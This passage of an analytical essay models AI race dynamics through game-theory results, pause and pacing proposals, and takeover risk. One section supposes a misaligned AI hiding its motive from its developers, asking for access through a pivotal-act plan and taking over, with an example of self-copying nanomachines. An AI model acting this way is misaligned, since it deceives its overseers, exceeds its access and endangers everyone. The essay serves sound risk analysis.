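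This makes it unlikely that a company could carry out a pivotal act in the open against its government's wishes. Officials stopped the use of the most capable models on the market within hours, over a fault that their developer considered minor. A government could also stop every developer in its own country this way, which would remove many of the draws without any superhuman AI, but it couldn't withdraw Kimi K2.7. The order governed who could use the models but didn't require Anthropic to delete them, and a company whose AI was doing secret research inside its own data centre might give officials nothing to react to until much later. Anthropic also obeyed at once, which an AI acting for itself might not do.

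### Aligned and misaligned leaders

If the leader's AI is aligned, the motive for stopping rivals from catching up has to come from the people who control it. They would have to decide that their judgement should override that of every other government and company. Most would have legal and moral reasons not to, and those cautious enough to align a powerful AI may be the least willing to use it this way. These reasons would not restrain people who want power. Aschenbrenner fears a dictator whom neither a coup nor an uprising could remove, because the police and soldiers would be loyal robots. Such a ruler might be very effective at stopping rivals.

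An aligned leader also has the harder job. It has to restrain its rivals without starting a nuclear war, and probably without killing many people, and then keep them restrained. It has to trust its AI enough to let it act at full power, while also holding its own country together. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* notes that it isn't clear whether a state that won the race could remain stable at home.

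Whatever its developers wanted, a misaligned AI would have a motive to stop other people from building AI, because they might build a competitor to it. If its developers already feared that somebody else was about to build a dangerous AI, it could hide its motive, offer them a plan for a pivotal act, and ask for the access it needed.

A misaligned AI could ignore most of what restrains a government, such as casualties, legitimacy and the difficulty of governing afterwards. Threatening cities with nuclear weapons would not deter an AI that didn't care about cities, though it would still care about its chips and electricity, which a nuclear war would also destroy. An AI that killed the people who run power stations would soon lose power unless it had replaced them first. Yudkowsky thinks a powerful enough AI could do so. In his example, it emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins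 to order, persuades someone to mix the results, and so builds microscopic machines that copy themselves. If that is impossible or takes many years, a misaligned AI would have to keep people alive and working for much longer, giving them more time to notice. A failed attempt that became public might also build more support for an international ban than any argument.

### What the chance of closing the window depends on

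In the formula, c applies only to a leader whose own deployment went well. The power of a misaligned leader belongs in q, because a misaligned deployment ends in catastrophe only if the AI is strong enough to win. The military question therefore affects both c and q. If a short lead is enough to defeat everyone, it is easier both for an aligned leader to close the window and for a misaligned AI to take over.

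Suppose 10% of deployments are misaligned. If victory is easy, every misaligned AI wins and an aligned leader stops the others 80% of the time, so the total risk over forty deployments is about 28%. If victory is hard, only a tenth of misaligned AIs win and no leader ever stops the others, so each deployment carries a 1% risk and the total is 33%. The totals are similar, but the danger is concentrated in the first few deployments when victory is easy and spread over all forty when it is hard. Someone who argues that a leader could easily stop the others should therefore also expect the first misaligned AI to be very dangerous.

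For an aligned leader acting alone, c is the chance that four conditions all hold. Its lead must last longer than its plan takes, which today would favour plans that need only software. Its people must be willing to act. Its own government and foreign saboteurs must not stop it first. It must then keep its rivals from starting again. If each condition had a 70% chance, given the ones before it, c would be 24%. To reach the 80% assumed in some earlier calculations, each would need a chance of about 95%. The estimate is rough, and a very large lead would improve all four chances at once. A government would start with some advantages over a company, since it doesn't need anyone's permission and can offer rivals a treaty. An agreement could also close the window without any single leader, and c would then depend on verification and on how many chips escaped it.

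How long a leader must restrain its rivals may matter as much as how the restraint begins. If it has a 10% chance each year of losing its hold, it has an 81% chance of keeping it for two years and a 35% chance of keeping it for ten. Rapid progress on alignment and defence would therefore raise c even if the leader became no stronger, because it would need to restrain its rivals for less time.

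## Game-theory models: what a race to be first does to safety

A developer partly chooses the risk of its own first draw, because it decides how long to work on safety before going ahead. If it believes that the first powerful AI will settle everything, it has a strong reason to cut that work short. A winner-takes-all prize can reduce the number of draws while making the draw that counts more dangerous. The added danger can arise even if the prize isn't real, as long as developers believe in it. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can be used to work out how large the effect could be.

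### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model that later work often starts from. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI:

1. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.
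4. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between teams. Teams don't care who wins if e is 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, both know this, and e is 0.5. If the leader took every precaution, the second team could overtake it while keeping its own safety just under 0.7. That would give the second team an expected payoff of almost 0.7, compared with 0.5 if it let the leader win. The leader therefore cuts its safety to 0.6, the point at which the second team no longer gains by undercutting it. To win, the second team would have to cut its own safety to 0.3, for an expected payoff of 0.3, which is the same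 as it gets by letting the leader win (0.6 × 0.5). The leader wins, with a 40% risk of disaster.

When capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e, capped at 1. With e at 1, a lead of 0.3 leaves a 70% risk. The leader takes this risk because of the second team, even though that team never wins in this version.

The table gives the average risk from the model's formulas when μ is 1. At that value, dropping every precaution can make up for the largest possible difference in capability.

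| Teams | Enmity (e) | Teams know no capabilities, not even their own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Extra teams raise the risk in every column. Armstrong and colleagues found that they can lower it, but only when each team knows just its own capability and μ is much larger, so that capability matters far more than cutting corners. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. With e at 0.5, five teams become safer than two once μ passes about 3.8.

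The risk also rises when teams know more about their positions in the race. A team that sees a rival just behind it knows it has to hurry, while a team that doesn't know where it stands would give up safety for an uncertain gain. In the model, the race always ends with the first AI, so the total risk is the risk from that AI. For two hostile, well-informed teams it is 67%, about twice the 33% total from forty independent risks of 1% each.

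The leading AI companies publish their scores and were roughly tied in late November 2026. With no lead, the model gives a safety level of zero for any enmity above zero, but companies clearly don't behave like that. This is most likely because none of them thinks its next release will end the race, while a careless release could lose it customers or prompt the government to act against it. Their current caution is therefore weak evidence of how they would act if they believed one release would end the race.

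### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

People who defend racing often describe it as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when this is true in a RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. Accelerating makes a country more likely to be first, but if either country accelerates, the risk rises for both.

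Suppose accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 75%, and being first is worth 8 units more than being second. The expected gain is 2 units. If the shared cost is below 2, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If the cost is above 2, neither country wants to accelerate as long as the other doesn't, but each will accelerate if it expects the other to.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again each round until one of them builds AGI. A country can then punish another for cheating by accelerating in every later round. This threat works best when AGI is probably many rounds away and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. The threat is weak when AGI may arrive in the next round, so a fast takeoff would weaken cooperation just when the danger was greatest. However, Root (2026) found in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial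 General Intelligence* that adding cumulative existential risk to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumption driving a race to superintelligence also implies that the race isn't a prisoner's dilemma. The assumption is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, rivals have a reason to attack the project before it finishes. Losing control of the AI would also endanger the state that built it, and control is hardest when an AI improves very quickly, as it would have to do to gain such an advantage. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the AI could overpower their own country's institutions. Both sides should therefore prefer that neither builds superintelligence.

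They call this situation a *trust dilemma*, in which each side wants to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. (These numbers follow their text. Their table swaps the last two, which would make holding back the best choice whatever the rival did.) A state should then hold back if it thinks there is at least an 11% chance that its rival will too, which supports their claim that inspections don't have to be perfect. If each state got only 3 when both held back, that threshold would rise to 50%.

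The conclusion depends on how bad governments think a disaster would be. According to *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, a 10% chance of doom is enough to turn the race into a trust dilemma if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. If doom is 99 times as bad, a 1% chance is enough. These thresholds don't depend on how bad it would be to lose. A commenter pointed out that leaders might weigh things differently, since superintelligence could offer them a chance to live more or less indefinitely. The race could therefore be a prisoner's dilemma for them even if it is a trust dilemma for their populations.

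*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three risks: a rival may win, the race may lead to war, and people may lose control of the AI. Each risk makes the others worse. A state that fears being overtaken has a reason to loosen its safety rules and to hand military decisions to machines. Nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles, so both sides could go into a crisis expecting to win. Secrecy would also make it harder to work together on safety.

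They see little sign that China is racing towards superintelligence, and warn that American talk of a race could start one. This is a serious danger in a trust dilemma, where each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, but such talk would hardly matter in a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is each side's best choice either way.

### When a pause is better than a race

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) models two states that can each pause or race. Pausing removes all risk of catastrophe. Racing makes a state more likely to build superintelligence first, but carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it does. A state gets 1 for a safe win and 1 − W if its rival wins safely, where W is the winner's advantage. Both lose C if the winner's AI escapes control, and C can be larger than 1.

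A state's chance of winning depends on its lead in capability and on σ, which measures uncertainty about what building superintelligence requires. When σ is small, even a slight lead nearly guarantees victory. The table uses the model's formulas to show how large C must be before a state prefers to pause. Racing while the other state pauses gives an advantage equal to 0.15 in capability, so a lead of 0.2 is just too large for a rival to close by cutting corners.

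| Situation | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| States level, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| States level, W = 1, σ = 0.2 | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| States level, W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
| Leader with a lead of 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | always | C above 1.4 |
| Follower in the same race | C above 3.6 | C above 16.4 |

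In the first row, two evenly matched states each race whatever the other does if they think catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good. If the ratio is between 1.6 and 8.9, they face a trust dilemma, and above 8.9 each would pause even if the other didn't. Greater uncertainty or a smaller prize makes a pause easier to sustain. Persuading a government that the first superintelligence will win everything therefore makes it less willing to pause.

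Under a pause in this model, one of the states still builds superintelligence, but with no risk, so Roussel and colleagues are in effect comparing a dangerous race with a safe one. If a pause instead meant that nobody built it, as in the LessWrong essay, a 15% risk would stop a state from racing alone only if doom were at least 5.7 times as bad as winning was good. Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge that the loser might still build its own superintelligence, which would add another chance of doom.

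They argue that governments are starting to take C more seriously. They cite opinion polls, the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, signed by more than 30,000 people, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year. But these are better evidence of public and expert concern than of what the leaders of the two main rivals would do. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying in 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

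### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner's essay series draws a different lesson from the danger of a close race, arguing that a country far enough ahead could "cash in" part of its lead by slowing down during the intelligence explosion to work on alignment. The models partly support this. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader chooses more safety as its lead grows, and in the table above, the leader is much more willing to pause than two evenly matched states are.

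The question is how many months ahead a leader would be. The formula in Armstrong's model can measure that lead in months if one unit of capability is the delay that complete safety would cause. The table gives the risk of disaster when e is 1.

| Delay needed for complete safety | Lead of 1 month | Lead of 3 months | Lead of 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 months | 83% | 50% | 0% |
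| 12 months | 92% | 75% | 50% |

In Karnofsky's hopeful case, safety takes about 10% more effort, which would add roughly two months to an eighteen-month takeoff. A three-month lead, typical of the leading companies so far, would be longer than that delay. If alignment takes an extra year, no lead that a major company has recently held would be long enough. The difficulty of alignment therefore matters at least as much as the size of the lead, and nobody knows how difficult it is.

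A leader might get somewhat more time than these leads suggest, because a follower can take longer to catch up than its lag implies, as happens in Gan's model. The leader would not get this extra time if the follower stole its AI.

A rival may keep racing while the leader slows down. In the moratorium model, when the leader is 0.2 ahead and C lies between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the follower races. In the model, this lowers the risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 6%, but it also lowers the leader's chance of winning from 88% to 62%, so a government that hated its rival enough would refuse to pause.

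Katzke and Futerman doubt that a rival would let a clear leader get that far. They think the rival would hold off attacking only if it didn't understand what was at stake, if the leader had deceived it, or if it expected to win the race itself. The last condition requires a race so close that there is no lead to use. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner assumes the leader will care about safety once it is ahead, though the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be aligned.

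### Keeping developers level

Several proposals in 2026 aim to make each draw safer without relying on one winner. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called in September for companies to slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He blamed commercial incentives for a "race to the bottom". White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed the call, while policymakers' reactions were mixed.

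In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next. The essay says AI development is not a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, because the risk depends on how people build the technology, as the race models also assume. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei also disclosed a training delay.

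At the end of the month, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that companies would need safeguards in place before each step up in capability. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a shared yardstick, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). The AI Futures Project's AI 2040 plan goes further and would put off superintelligence for more than a decade.

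In Armstrong's model, a safety level that every team had to meet would work well, because no team could gain speed by dropping below it. The leader could then be careful however close the second team was. Such a rule would be hard to enforce. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, is easy to calculate, but further training can make a model much better at solving problems without making it much better at predicting text. A company could therefore get around a limit on perplexity alone.

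Enforcement would also require developers to show one another, or a regulator, how capable their AI was. If the agreement then collapsed, the developers would be close in capability and would know it, which in the model is a very dangerous way to start a race. Pacing replaces the safety margin that a lead provides with a rule, so it is worthwhile only if developers follow the rule.

If only American companies waited 60 to 90 days, a single wait could use up most of the 93-day lead that Raschka measured over the best Chinese open-weight model, although China's smaller stock of chips would slow its developers. Waiting before each new generation would require China to agree to do the same, or to be much further behind than public scores suggest.

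A long delay requires an even lower risk each month. If three companies each ran the AI Futures Project's example limit of 1% a month from now until 2040, they would almost certainly cause a catastrophe. To keep the total risk to 10%, each would have to average about 0.02% a month. Companies would therefore have to keep the AI they use during the delay well below the level at which it could cause a catastrophe, and safety research would have to progress enough to justify going beyond that level.

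Rendall and colleagues suggest that states share what they learn about alignment, which needs no agreement about pace. Each state has a reason to do so because none wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence. The United States did something similar during the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety methods would reduce the delay that precautions cause, so in Armstrong's model a developer with the same lead could be safer. It would also help whoever came first. The main drawback is that some alignment methods also make AI more useful, so sharing them could speed up the developers who receive them.
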